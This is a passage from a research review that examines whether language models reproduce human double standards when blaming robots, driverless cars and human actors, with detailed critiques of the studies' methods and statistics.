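Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) reported different results in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*. They entered 12 scenarios into the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and compared the answers with those of 1,675 Iranian bilinguals from earlier studies. Some scenarios required rating each option from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral).

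In one dilemma, a hospital director can take a young man off a ventilator, reduce his oxygen, or do nothing while five COVID-19 patients go without. About 75% of people gave doing nothing a 1, the lowest rating. ChatGPT also gave it 1, and Claude gave it 2. The two models gave the same ratings to doing nothing in a car crash, where 82% of people chose 1. Claude was more tolerant of inaction when a company could save its staff by sacrificing one employee. It rated doing nothing 4, while 60% of people chose 1.

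In a version of the trolley dilemma with three choices, 39% of people did nothing, 34% flipped the switch and 27% pushed a stranger off a footbridge. Both models flipped the switch, so if anything they were more likely to act than people were in this dilemma.

These results don't necessarily contradict Cheung and colleagues, who asked what someone should do. A model that rates each option separately can condemn inaction and still rate the alternatives no better. The scenarios also differed, and many used by Barabadi and colleagues make inaction look terrible.

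In four other dilemmas, the models had to answer yes or no to pushing the stranger, keeping money from a lost wallet, lying on a résumé, or having lunch with a judge to win a case. Both models answered "no" every time. Barabadi and colleagues interpret this as following moral rules, but a bias towards "no" would produce the same eight answers. That bias probably doesn't fully explain them, since both models approved of the director taking his own son off a ventilator to save five patients.

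The evidence from the models is limited. Barabadi and colleagues compared one response from each model with the spread of answers from hundreds of people. They also report consistency of 82.4% for ChatGPT and 70.6% for Claude. They describe these figures in a table as agreement between older and newer versions of each model, but in the text as a check on reordered answer options. Either way, about 18% of ChatGPT's choices and 29% of Claude's changed.

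### Why omission bias doesn't predict the asymmetry

Many of these dilemmas put the reader in the actor's place, and none has a robot as the actor. When the reader is a model, "you" is ambiguous, and the model's answer doesn't show whether it is judging what a person should do or what an AI should do. Barabadi and colleagues sometimes got the reply that an AI has no moral preferences, and then asked again for a choice.

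Even if "you" always meant a human, the results would supply only half of what the inaction asymmetry requires. Call the blame for acting minus the blame for doing nothing an actor's omission bias. The interaction formula then becomes:

interaction = omission bias for the human − omission bias for the robot

Studies with human actors give evidence only about the first term. The table uses invented blame ratings from 0 to 100 to show what those studies leave unresolved. The row for people repeats the earlier example.

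| | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing | Omission bias, human | Omission bias, robot | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 20 | −5 | 25 |
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 95 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Model C | 80 | 20 | 70 | 35 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Model D | 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 80 | −20 |

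All four models judge the human identically, with an omission bias three times that of people, so any test with only human actors would give them the same score. Model A judges action harshly whether the actor is a robot or a human. Model C shows the same interaction as people between the type of actor and whether it acts. Model D shows the reverse interaction, because it judges killing most harshly when a robot does it.

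Model B gives the robot 15 extra points of blame whatever it does. It would show a double standard in other tests, such as those in which Chu and colleagues found that models blame a driverless car more than a human driver. But its interaction is zero. A model can share the human tendencies to blame action and to blame machines without reproducing the inaction asymmetry, which appears only if the extra blame for the machine depends on its choice.

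The simplest prediction for a chat model is therefore a large omission bias and an interaction near zero, as in models A and B. This assumes that whatever makes chat models favour inaction applies equally to robots and humans, which nobody has tested. Model D is also plausible, since a chat model might learn to be especially cautious about machines that take lives.

Extreme ratings could also create a false asymmetry. Suppose model B gave the human 95 points for acting instead of 80. The extra 15 points for the robot would bring its rating to 110, but the scale stops at 100. The interaction would then be (35 − 100) − (20 − 95) = 10, solely because of that limit. This is a practical concern with language models. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports that GPT-3.5 gave nearly uniform answers on whether to push a large man off a footbridge to save five people,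 even when the prompt assigned it a random age, race and religion.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A proper test would tell the four versions of each story in the third person, so that the actor is clearly a robot or a human. The model would read each version in a fresh session and rate the actor's blame from 0 to 100. Blame is the natural main measure because, in the mine experiments, people's asymmetry appeared in blame. Ratings also seem to depend less on phrasing than yes-or-no answers do. In Huang's tests, a model's scores on a scale from −1 to 1 typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent rating questions, whereas changing the form of a yes-or-no question could shift answers by as much as 0.9.

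Questions about permissibility usually take a yes-or-no answer, so researchers should ask them both ways to detect a bias towards either answer. Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time to "Is it permissible for the robot to switch the train?" and 20% of the time to "Is it impermissible?" The first result implies 30% approval and the second 80%. Their average, 55%, is the better estimate, and the 50-point difference measures the bias towards "no". If that bias is equally strong in stories about robots and humans, it doesn't affect the difference in approval between them. If it is stronger in robot stories, a test with only one wording would make it look like a double standard.

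Any test with labelled options should also vary the labels and the order of the options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's driverless-car test on Llama 2 7B, then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" in the same 50,000 scenarios. Nearly all the model's apparent preferences, which included one for action over inaction, reversed because it now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Similarly, when researchers asked GPT-3.5 about its politics, it called itself strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs with that option last, and strongly liberal in 99.3% after they reversed the list.

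Another way around the problem is to remove the answer options. Huang let models state their decisions in free text and had a second model classify them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and the results closely tracked the models' ratings.

The stories need to be new, because the mine dilemma may be in a model's training data. There also need to be many of them, because thousands of answers about one mine would be weak evidence about dilemmas in general. Huang treats the dilemma, not the prompt, as the unit of evidence, so 1.35 million prompts supply at most 18 independent cases for each comparison. Writing more stories need not be slow. Lee and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 680 existing scenarios and obtained 657 usable pairs.

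Their method of reversing what happens by default would also separate blame for a robot's passivity from blame for the number of deaths. The mine story cannot do this, because doing nothing in it also leads to more deaths. In a reversed version, the train is already heading for the single miner, and the actor could send it towards the four. Doing nothing then saves more lives, so any extra blame for a robot that stands by must be for its passivity.

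People should judge the same stories in the same month as the models, since new stories may not produce the familiar human pattern. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, 100 people rated how permissible harm was, and whether it came from action or omission had no credible effect on their ratings. The study would also need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as small as the one Komatsu and colleagues found in the chute story.

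The researcher should decide in advance how to handle refusals. Oh and Demberg had to discard about a fifth of Llama 2's answers in their initial replication because the model did not clearly choose either case. If a model refuses more often when the actor is a robot, discarding those answers would make the remaining robot judgments unrepresentative, so the results should include the refusal rate for each of the four versions. Running the test on both the raw and chat versions of Llama 3.1 would show whether the training that seems to have given the model its omission bias also changed how it judges robots that do nothing.

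## Do language models rate everyday behaviour differently when a robot does it?

People sometimes react differently to everyday behaviour, such as serving tea, greeting diners or declining to fetch someone's lunch, when a robot does it. Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether language models do the same by repeating a study of these reactions on five models. The most powerful, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, captured part of people's double standard about intention, but little or nothing of those about desirability and surprise. The researchers' conclusion that all five models had trouble distinguishing robot actors from human ones is therefore somewhat too broad.

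### The human ratings

The human data come from Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle; Malle also led the mine experiments. They gave people a list of behaviours, performed either by humans or by robots, and asked how desirable, intentional and surprising each one was. In one, a robot nurse looking after an older man with high blood pressure gives him tea when he asks for a second cup of coffee. In another, a managing director asks a personal assistant robot to get him some lunch while it is sorting files, and it replies, "Not now, please." In a third, a security robot steps in front of a fleeing pickpocket and grabs his arm.

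De Graaf and Malle published the ratings in two papers. *People's Judgments of Human and Robot Behaviors*, a two-page late-breaking report at the 2018 ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, covers behaviours that people judged differently depending on whether a human or a robot performed them, and gives the size of each difference. The 2019 paper gives ratings for behaviours that people judged much the same for both actors. Wachowiak and colleagues list 239 participants for the 2018 study and 126 for the 2019 one.

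The sorting affects how to read all the results that follow, because only the second set of behaviours tests whether a model copies a double standard. On the first set, people hardly distinguished between robots and humans, so a model that ignored the word "robot" would match their ratings almost as well.

### What the models reproduced

Wachowiak and colleagues told each chat model that it was a participant in a research experiment, then gave it one behaviour and one question at a time. The models rated desirability and intentionality from −5 to 5 and surprise from 0 to 7. The original papers did not include the exact questions, so the researchers wrote short questions of their own. They avoided adjusting the wording to bring the models' answers closer to people's.

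They also checked whether the models might have memorised the published ratings. When they reworded the descriptions in the first set of behaviours, GPT-4's average correlation with people's ratings fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81. In the 2018 paper, the ratings are in a separate table from the descriptions, which makes them hard to memorise.

For each behaviour in the second set, Wachowiak and colleagues calculated the difference between the robot's and the human's scores, then correlated each model's differences with people's. The table shows these correlations beside each model's average correlation on the behaviours that people judged similarly for both actors.

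| Model | Behaviours judged alike (average) | Gap in intentionality | Gap in desirability | Gap in surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, chat | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, chat | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| GPT-3, raw text predictor | −0.08 | none | none | −0.28 |

"None" means that GPT-3 gave the same score every time, so no correlation could be calculated. On the behaviours judged alike, GPT-4 did well for both actors, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.86 for robots and 0.79 to 0.85 for humans. Of the 13 correlations on gaps, only GPT-4's 0.64 for intentionality was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

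Models that agreed more with people's ratings overall were not reliably better at capturing the gaps. GPT-4's three correlations on gaps average 0.29, only slightly more than GPT-3.5's 0.24. The larger LLaMA-2 model easily beat the smaller one on the behaviours judged alike, but its correlations on gaps average zero, while the smaller model's average 0.22. The differences in gap correlations are too small to rank the models.

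GPT-4's trouble doesn't seem to come from a lack of knowledge about robots. In a separate test, Wachowiak and colleagues described to the models 16 videos in which a robot did things such as fail to grasp a box or drive between two people who were talking. The models rated whether the robot should, for example, apologise, explain itself or ask for help. GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.82 with those of the 186 people who had watched the videos. The test didn't include humans doing the same things, so it couldn't measure a gap between ratings of robots and humans.

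### Same score, or different scores in the wrong places?

Wachowiak and colleagues say the correlations are low because models tend to give a behaviour the same score whoever performs it, while people differentiate. The correlations can't establish this, because they would also be low if a model had a double standard of its own and scored robots and humans very differently, but not on the behaviours where people do. They have put all the model outputs online, so anyone could count how often the human and robot scores were identical.

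Even without that count, the correlations rule out the strongest version of the claim. If GPT-4 had given both actors the same intentionality score every time, its gaps would all have been zero and there would have been no correlation to report. It is possible to work out how many of its gaps must have differed from zero. When several behaviours have the same gap, the Spearman correlation gives each of them the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. With n behaviours, of which t have a gap of zero, and no ties among people's gaps, the highest possible correlation is

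maximum correlation = √(1 − (t³ − t) ÷ (n³ − n))

If a model rated the robot and the human differently on only one of 20 behaviours, the correlation between its gaps and people's could not exceed 0.38, even if people's gap was largest on that behaviour. The limit is 0.52 with two such behaviours, 0.62 with three and 0.70 with four. To reach 0.64, GPT-4 would therefore have had to give the two actors different intentionality scores on at least four of the 20 behaviours. If it did so on only four, they would have had to be almost exactly the ones where people's gaps were largest. More likely, it distinguished the actors on more behaviours but less precisely.

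The same limits make the low figures hard to interpret. GPT-4's 0.20 for desirability could come from one well-placed difference or a dozen badly placed ones.

A correlation of gaps depends only on their order, so a model could also match people's average gap, rating everything about one point more surprising when a robot did it, and still have a correlation near zero. Without the average gaps, we can't tell whether any of the models reproduced, ignored, exaggerated or reversed the double standard.

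### Whole-number answers

Some of the identical scores may be due to the method. People's ratings are averages over many participants, so they can show a gap as small as 0.4. Each model's rating was a single whole number, its most likely answer, so its gaps were also whole numbers.

In an invented example, a model answers 2 in 90% of cases and 3 in 10% when asked about a human, and 2 in 55% and 3 in 45% when asked about a robot. The averages are 2.10 and 2.45, a gap of 0.35, but if a study records only the most likely answer, the gap is zero because that answer is 2 both times. Now suppose the model answers 2 in 60% of cases for the human and 45% for the robot, and 3 otherwise. The averages are 2.40 and 2.55, a gap of 0.15, but the recorded gap is 1 because the most likely answer changes from 2 to 3.

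This rounding hardly matters when a researcher compares ratings of different behaviours, which can be many points apart, but it matters a great deal for gaps of a point or less. Wachowiak and colleagues discuss averaging all the possible answers instead, weighted by their probabilities, and report that this changed the results only slightly in their earlier research. However, that research concerned intuitions about space and language, not differences between pairs of ratings. Asking the same question many times, as Chu and colleagues did with the supermarket crash, would also recover the fractions.

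The way GPT-4 used the scale may also have hidden gaps between its ratings of robots and humans. It tended towards the extremes, and gave a 7 for surprise to behaviour that people on average found only somewhat surprising. If it gave both the robot and the human a 7, it could not rate the robot as more surprising. It also rated robot behaviour about 1.3 points more desirable than people did where people's feelings were mixed. Raising both actors' scores equally would not change the gap, except near the top of the scale, where it would shrink.

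Refusals could also distort the gaps. The smaller LLaMA-2 model declined to answer eight questions and the larger one declined one, on the grounds that judging such behaviour was unethical. One of these questions described a security officer shooting a man who was breaking into a building. Wachowiak and colleagues filled in each missing answer with the model's median answer. This is a reasonable stopgap for a single actor, but if a model rated the robot and refused to rate the human, the gap would compare its score for that behaviour with its median across other behaviours.

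### Few behaviours and noisy gaps

A correlation over a handful of behaviours can change a lot if one or two of them change. The significance results give a rough idea of how many there were, because the same correlation is stronger evidence when it is based on more behaviours. For 0.64 to be significant and 0.47 not to be, there must have been between about 13 and 30 behaviours.

With 20 behaviours, the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4's correlations are about 0.28 to 0.84 for intentionality, −0.27 to 0.59 for desirability, and −0.42 to 0.47 for surprise. The intervals overlap, so it isn't certain that GPT-4 was better at reproducing the double standard about intention than the other two. But the upper ends for desirability and surprise are well below the correlations of 0.79 to 0.86 that GPT-4 reached on the behaviours people judged alike, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the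 contrast.

The gaps measured in people also contain chance variation, which no model could be expected to copy. Each gap is the difference between the average ratings of two separate groups, so it carries the sampling error of both. Suppose 30 people rated each version, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Each average would then have a standard error of 0.46 points, and each gap one of 0.65. If the true gaps had a standard deviation of one point across behaviours, a model that knew them exactly would still have a correlation of only about 0.84 with the measured gaps. Ratings of a single actor might vary more across behaviours, and with a standard deviation of three points the limit would be 0.99.

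If all 239 participants rated every behaviour for their actor, about 120 people rated each version and the limit for gaps rises to 0.95. If only 30 people rated each version and the true gaps varied by only half a point, the limit falls to 0.61. Noise in the human data could make a model that reproduces human gaps well look mediocre, but it is unlikely to lower that model's score to GPT-4's 0.03 for surprise. Researchers can estimate the limit from the data by randomly splitting the participants in half and checking how well one half's gaps predict the other's.

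The way de Graaf and Malle selected the behaviours makes the problem worse. Researchers who test many behaviours and keep those with a large gap tend to keep ones where chance widened it. In the example with 30 raters, a measured gap of two points would on average correspond to a true gap of about 1.4, if true gaps centre on zero. New participants would probably show smaller gaps for the same behaviours, and perhaps none for a few of them. A model that gave both actors the same score on those few would disagree with this sample even though it matched people in general.

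Selection can also raise or lower the correlation, depending on the direction of the gaps. If robots scored much higher than humans on some of the behaviours and much lower on others, a model would only need to predict the direction of each gap to do well. But if nearly all the gaps went the same way, it would have to predict which of several similar gaps was slightly larger, and noise would obscure those differences.

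People and models also did slightly different tasks. Each participant rated a list of behaviours, so someone reading only about robots might have judged each act against what the other robots on the list did. The models saw one behaviour at a time. Wachowiak and colleagues had tried giving them all the items at once, but the models often repeated a single score. Part of the human gap may come from comparing behaviours, and a model that never saw the list could not reproduce that part.

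### Reasoning step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, often helps with problems in logic or arithmetic. Wachowiak and colleagues tested it on GPT-4 by adding "Let's think step-by-step" to each prompt, and GPT-4's agreement with people fell in every test. The average correlation dropped by 0.15 for the robot's communication, 0.12 for the behaviours judged alike, and 0.24 for the gaps between actors, where it fell from 0.29 to about 0.05.

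The researchers suggest that whether a behaviour deserves a 3 or a 5 depends on preference and intuition, so there is no correct answer to find by reasoning. That would explain the fall in general. It may have been largest for gaps because the model reasons about the robot and the human in separate sessions. If it considers different details in each, the scores can drift apart for reasons unrelated to the actor, and the gap reflects the drift in both scores. A model might also reason that the same act deserves the same score, which would remove a gap it would otherwise have shown. Reading the written reasoning would help to tell these explanations apart.

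The size of the fall is uncertain because, with about 20 behaviours, a drop of 0.24 is roughly equal to the standard error of a single correlation, though the average of three is somewhat steadier. GPT-4 also didn't always follow the instruction. In the communication test it sometimes gave no reasoning, or gave its score before its reasons. When Wachowiak and colleagues explicitly told it to give its reasons first, it did, but its correlation with people was still 0.15 lower than without reasoning.

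Many models released since then by default write out reasoning before they answer. If the effect is real, they could match people's gaps less well than GPT-4 does, even though they are generally more capable. A new test should therefore run each model with reasoning on and off.

### Evidence from newer models

*Robots in the City* (2026) compared people's reactions to robots on city streets with those of two newer open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The models answered as personas matched to the human respondents by gender and age group. In each trial, respondents chose between two options, each with a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot.

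When the alternative was no robot, people chose the delivery robot in 59% of trials, compared with 53% for Qwen and 48% for Gemma. They chose the humanoid in 28% of trials, compared with 13% for Qwen and 37% for Gemma. People chose the delivery robot over no robot more often at night (68% of trials) than in the daytime (51%), and both models' choices rose by a similar amount. The largest disagreement was over the choice between the two robots.

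The study has no human actor in the robot's place, so it can't show whether the models rate robots and humans differently. It does show that Qwen and Gemma can pick up a shift in people's attitudes to robots when the setting changes. But neither model matched people well on which kind of robot they would rather have on the street, and a test of double standards also depends on comparing two actors in the same scene.

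## Do language models blame a driverless car more than a human driver?

In 2023, GPT-4 blamed a driverless car and its manufacturer more than a human driver. Chu and colleagues gave crash stories to GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 in three studies, two of which asked about blame. GPT-4 showed this pattern in both, as people do, and GPT-3.5 showed it in one. This is the most direct published evidence of a language model copying a human double standard about machines. But both blame questions asked about the automated driving system "and its manufacturer" together, so it is unclear how much of the blame was for the system itself.

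### When the driver or the car causes the crash

The human data for the first study came from experiments published in 2022 by Liu and Du; Peng Liu is also the corresponding author of Chu and colleagues' paper. The experiments used crashes of semi-automated cars, in which a person and a machine share the driving. The Society for Risk Analysis reported in *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) that people assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer than to a human driver, and thought the victim should receive more compensation when the automation caused the crash. They also judged these crashes more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed.

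Chu and colleagues repeated an experiment in which 325 Chinese participants had read a news report about a crash that killed a pedestrian. Either the driver or the automated system caused the crash, depending on the version. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated the blame of the system and its manufacturer at 7.92 and the driver's at 7.42, a gap of 0.50 (d = 0.27). They rated how far each had caused the death at 7.90 and 7.22, a gap of 0.68 (d = 0.36).

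Two researchers then entered the same instructions, in Chinese, into ChatGPT's website. They aimed for 90 fresh chats with each model for each version, and collected most of the answers in July and August 2023. When a model refused to answer or gave a range instead of a number, they asked again, up to three times.

GPT-4 reproduced the double standard on this crash. It gave the driverless car 9.01 points of blame and the human driver 8.30, a gap of 0.71 (d = 0.99). It rated them 9.73 and 9.32 for causing the death, a gap of 0.41 (d = 0.75). GPT-4's gap was 1.4 times people's for blame and 0.6 times people's for causing the death, but people's gaps are too uncertain to distinguish either ratio from 1. For example, the 95% confidence interval for their blame gap runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 points.

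The smaller gap for causing the death is probably due to the scale's upper limit. GPT-4 rated the driver 9.32 out of 10, so its gap could not exceed 0.68. To match people's gap, it would have had to rate the machine 10 in every chat.

GPT-3.5 showed no detectable double standard. It blamed the driverless car slightly less than the human driver (d = −0.24) and held the car slightly more responsible for causing the death (d = 0.10), but chance could easily explain both differences. It also gave a neutral 5 in 23.6% of its answers, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4, though most often when asked about its own feelings. Giving both actors a 5 pulls the gap towards zero, so neutral answers may partly explain why GPT-3.5 showed no double standard.

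Only one party was at fault in this crash too, but when people and machines share control, both can fail at once. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes cars in which the human drives and the machine intervenes only in danger, and others in which the machine drives and the human must monitor it. Awad and colleagues found that people blame the human more when both fail, in either arrangement. Chu and colleagues did not test whether models copy that reversal.

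### When the crash is bad luck

The second study used four accidents in which neither the driver nor the car makes a mistake. They were taken from experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), in which 150 to 200 Americans judged each version. In the first, on a sunny day, a pedestrian runs in front of a supermarket chain's vehicle and ends up in hospital. In the second, the victim is a dog. In the third, on a windy day, the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian on the pavement. In the fourth, it seriously injures a dog instead.

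Hidalgo and colleagues' participants judged the driverless car more harshly than the human driver, though most of the differences were small. They rated its action as more harmful, less morally right and slightly more intentional, and held it more responsible.

Chu and colleagues gave these stories to the models in English and ran 132 chats per model for each version of each accident. They had registered their plan publicly beforehand, which limits the freedom to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. The models rated the same qualities from 0 to 1. The table shows the car's rating minus the driver's, combined across the four accidents, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

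| Question | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harmful was the action? | Car higher | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) |
| How morally right was it? | Car lower | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.02) | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) |
| How intentional was it? | Car higher | −0.08 (−0.13 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Is the driver responsible for it? | Car higher | Car lower in both falling-tree accidents | −0.07 (−0.11 to −0.03) |

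GPT-4 shared people's double standards about harm and moral rightness, reversed the one about intention, and partly reversed the one about responsibility. GPT-3.5 shared only the one about harm. Chu and colleagues did not have the individual human ratings, so the table can show whether a model's gap is in the same direction as people's but not how close the two gaps are in size.

Both models rated both actors' behaviour as unintentional, so the reversal on intention is a difference between two low scores. Their explanations often described a driverless car as following programmed algorithms and having no intentions. People's ratings of the crashes are more surprising, because when Hidalgo and colleagues asked about offensive advertisements or biased hiring, participants rated the human's action as more intentional than the machine's. GPT-4's intention ratings for the crashes match how people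 usually rate other scenarios.

The reversal on responsibility may have a different cause. This question did not mention a manufacturer, and the models wrote that the car's developers and operators should share the responsibility. The other two studies asked about the system and its manufacturer together, so the models did not have to divide responsibility between them.

Chu and colleagues also asked how much the models liked the driver, but they dropped the question from the analysis. GPT-3.5 usually refused to answer it, and GPT-4 usually gave the neutral 0.5.

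### A crash written for the test

Liu and Du's story and Hidalgo and colleagues' accidents had already been published, so the models' training data might have included them or summaries of people's reactions to them. For the third study, Chu and colleagues therefore wrote the supermarket story described earlier, in which a vehicle kills a pedestrian after swerving to avoid another that suddenly changes lane. The story is only partly new, because the cold and windy day, the supermarket chain, the swerve and the pedestrian on the pavement all come from one of the falling-tree accidents. A model could have recognised the setting, but there were no published ratings of this version to copy.

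In November 2023, 259 Chinese participants answered the questions on the survey platform Credamo, and the models answered them in English. As before, ratings of the machine cover the automated system and its manufacturer together.

| Question | Who answered | Driver | Machine | Gap | Gap ÷ people's gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | | 0.59 |
| Blame | GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 1.96 | 3.05 |
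| Blame | GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Causing the death | People | 6.08 | 6.82 | 0.74 | | 0.30 |
| Causing the death | GPT-4 | 6.45 | 7.89 | 1.44 | 1.95 | 1.13 |
| Causing the death | GPT-3.5 | 6.06 | 6.78 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 exaggerated people's double standard on both measures. Its blame gap was about twice people's, but its d was more than five times theirs because its answers varied less, with a spread of 0.95 points compared with about 2.5 for people.

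As noted earlier, d exaggerated GPT-3.5's blame gap, which was smaller than people's. The problem is even clearer in the model's ratings of who caused the death. These were within 0.04 points of people's for both actors, and the gap between actors was almost identical to theirs, yet d again made the model's double standard look twice as large. Someone looking only at d would conclude that both models exaggerated the double standard, even though GPT-3.5's ratings were very close to the human averages.

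A fairer standardised measure would divide every gap by the spread of people's answers. For blame, this gives 0.59 for people, 1.15 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for GPT-3.5. These figures are proportional to the raw gaps and can still be compared with results from other rating scales.

The gap in people's blame ratings is an estimate from a sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 2.1 points. GPT-4's gap of 2.92 points is well above that range, so its exaggeration is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 may have copied the full double standard, since its gap of 1.03 points is within the range.

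GPT-3.5's result is also uncertain because the reported statistics imply that nearly a quarter of its chats produced no valid blame rating (179 ratings from 234 chats). If the model declined to rate one actor more often than the other, the measured gap in blame could be inaccurate.

### Harsh on the car or lenient with the driver?

GPT-4's blame gap was larger than people's entirely because it blamed the human driver less, giving the driver 3.80 points where people gave 5.24. GPT-4 and people blamed the machine almost equally, at 6.72 and 6.73 points.

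Comparing the supermarket crash with the semi-automated one suggests why. In the semi-automated crash, the driver or the system was at fault, whereas in the supermarket crash another vehicle forced the swerve. People's blame was lower in the supermarket crash by 2.18 points for the driver and 1.19 for the machine. GPT-4's was lower by 4.50 and 2.29, about twice as much for each. The model may therefore have reacted too strongly to the absence of fault in general, which would double the difference between the two actors even if the model were not especially harsh on machines.

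This explanation is tentative, because the two crashes also differed in the level of automation, the language of the prompts and the people who gave the human ratings. A better test would vary fault within a single story, using four versions in which either a human or a machine is driving and either a driving error or bad luck causes the crash.

The results of Meier and colleagues suggest that the actor matters less when someone has clearly broken a norm, and people's answers to the two crashes also fit this idea. People's gap was only 0.50 points in the semi-automated crash, where someone had clearly failed, compared with 1.49 in the supermarket crash, where nobody had. If that pattern holds, researchers who test models only on clear driving errors will probably find only a small human gap for the models to copy, and may mistake it for a weak double standard.

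### Narrow answers in other experiments

Like GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, other language models give very similar answers from one chat to the next. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight published experiments on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. They found that the models tended to exaggerate effects seen in people, partly because the models' answers varied less than people's.

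One experiment described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring about its effect on the environment. The programme harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. Participants rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise he deserved. In the harmful version, the standard deviation of people's answers was 1.32, while the models' standard deviations averaged 0.30. In the helpful version, Claude 2.1 answered 3 every time.

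When answers vary this little, d can become very large. It reached 11.06 for the difference between the models' answers to the two versions. Averages on a scale from 0 to 6 can differ by at most 6 points, so a d that large requires a spread of 0.54 or less. It reflects the model's consistency more than how strongly the harm affected its judgment.

Experimenters can also partly control the spread of a model's answers by setting its temperature. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from the default of 1 to 1.2 because its answers varied too little at 1. Chu and colleagues kept the temperature at 1. Two teams could therefore ask the same model the same question, find the same raw gap and report different values of d.

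Raw gaps are a safer guide on rating scales, but answers that vary little can distort them too when the question is yes or no. When people were asked whether the chairman had acted intentionally, 82% said yes in the harmful version and 23% in the helpful one, a gap of 59 percentage points. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 all said yes every time in the harmful version and no every time in the helpful one, a gap of 100 points. People's percentages reflect disagreement between individuals, whereas a model that gives its favoured answer every time scores 0% or 100% even if it only leans towards that answer. A test that asked models yes-or-no questions about whether a car or a driver was to blame would be prone to the same problem.

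Models whose answers vary little do not always exaggerate human differences. In the experiment with the chairman, Claude 2.1's blame and praise differed less between the versions than people's did. In a newer example, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans* (2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each given a persona. Participants worked in pairs and rated their share of the credit for a successful harvest and of the blame for a capture. The agents used an average of 2.2 distinct points on the scale, compared with 4.0 for people, and chose the midpoint in 74% of trials.

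The agents favoured themselves less than people did. The more cautious person in each pair claimed 0.469 of the credit on average but accepted only 0.300 of the blame. The cautious agents took almost equal shares of the credit (0.434) and the blame (0.430). An agent that keeps answering near the midpoint has little room to favour itself, and a model that gave every driver and every car the midpoint would show no double standard.

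A model's average ratings can also vary less across stories than people's do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which models' average moral ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's but covered a much narrower range. This narrowing would tend to shrink a raw gap, while a small spread within one story inflates d. GPT-4's crash ratings did not show this narrowing, since its average blame for the driver ranged from 3.80 to 8.30 across the two crashes, compared with 5.24 to 7.42 for people.

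*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found a similarly uneven pattern when models stood in for people rating the accuracy of political headlines, with or without an AI's verdict on their credibility. Some models reproduced the direction of the effects seen in people, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. This fits the crash studies, where GPT-4 matched the direction of people's blame gap both times but its size only once.

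### The car or its manufacturer?

The blame gap is hard to interpret because the question about the driverless car covers both the system and its manufacturer, while the human version covers only the driver. In the supermarket crash, the driver's company might have trained him badly or sent him out in dangerous weather, but the question leaves it out.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives a human driver 4 points of blame, a driverless car 3 and the car's manufacturer 6 when asked about each separately. If asked about the car and manufacturer together, it might answer 6, for an actor gap of 2. If asked about the car alone, it would answer 3, for a gap of −1. The model would seem to copy people's double standard or reverse it, depending on whether the question mentioned the manufacturer.

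The real results contain a hint of this. Both models held the machine more responsible for causing the death in the supermarket crash, where the question included the manufacturer, but often held the car less responsible in the four bad-luck accidents, where the question left the manufacturer out. Chu and colleagues suggest that shared responsibility may explain the difference. But the questions also differed in meaning, since one asked who had caused the death and the other asked who was responsible for the action.

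Participants in Hidalgo and colleagues' experiments held the car more responsible even when nobody mentioned a manufacturer. If that carries over to blame, the joint wording matters more for the models than for people, and a comparison based on that wording would overstate how well the models reproduce the human double standard.

GPT-4's ratings of harm and moral rightness are better evidence that it judges a car more harshly than a person, because those questions asked only about the action of the driver or the car. Neither rating measures blame, though, and none of the paper's studies included a question about how much blame the car deserves on its own.

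A clearer test would ask about each party separately. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* asked mock jurors whether the victim, the user of an AI system and the company that deployed it had each helped to cause the harm. A crash study could ask the same about the driver or car, the manufacturer and the employer. Adding up the ratings would also show whether a model assigns more total blame when the car is driverless or divides the same amount among more parties.

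### One website, one company, two languages

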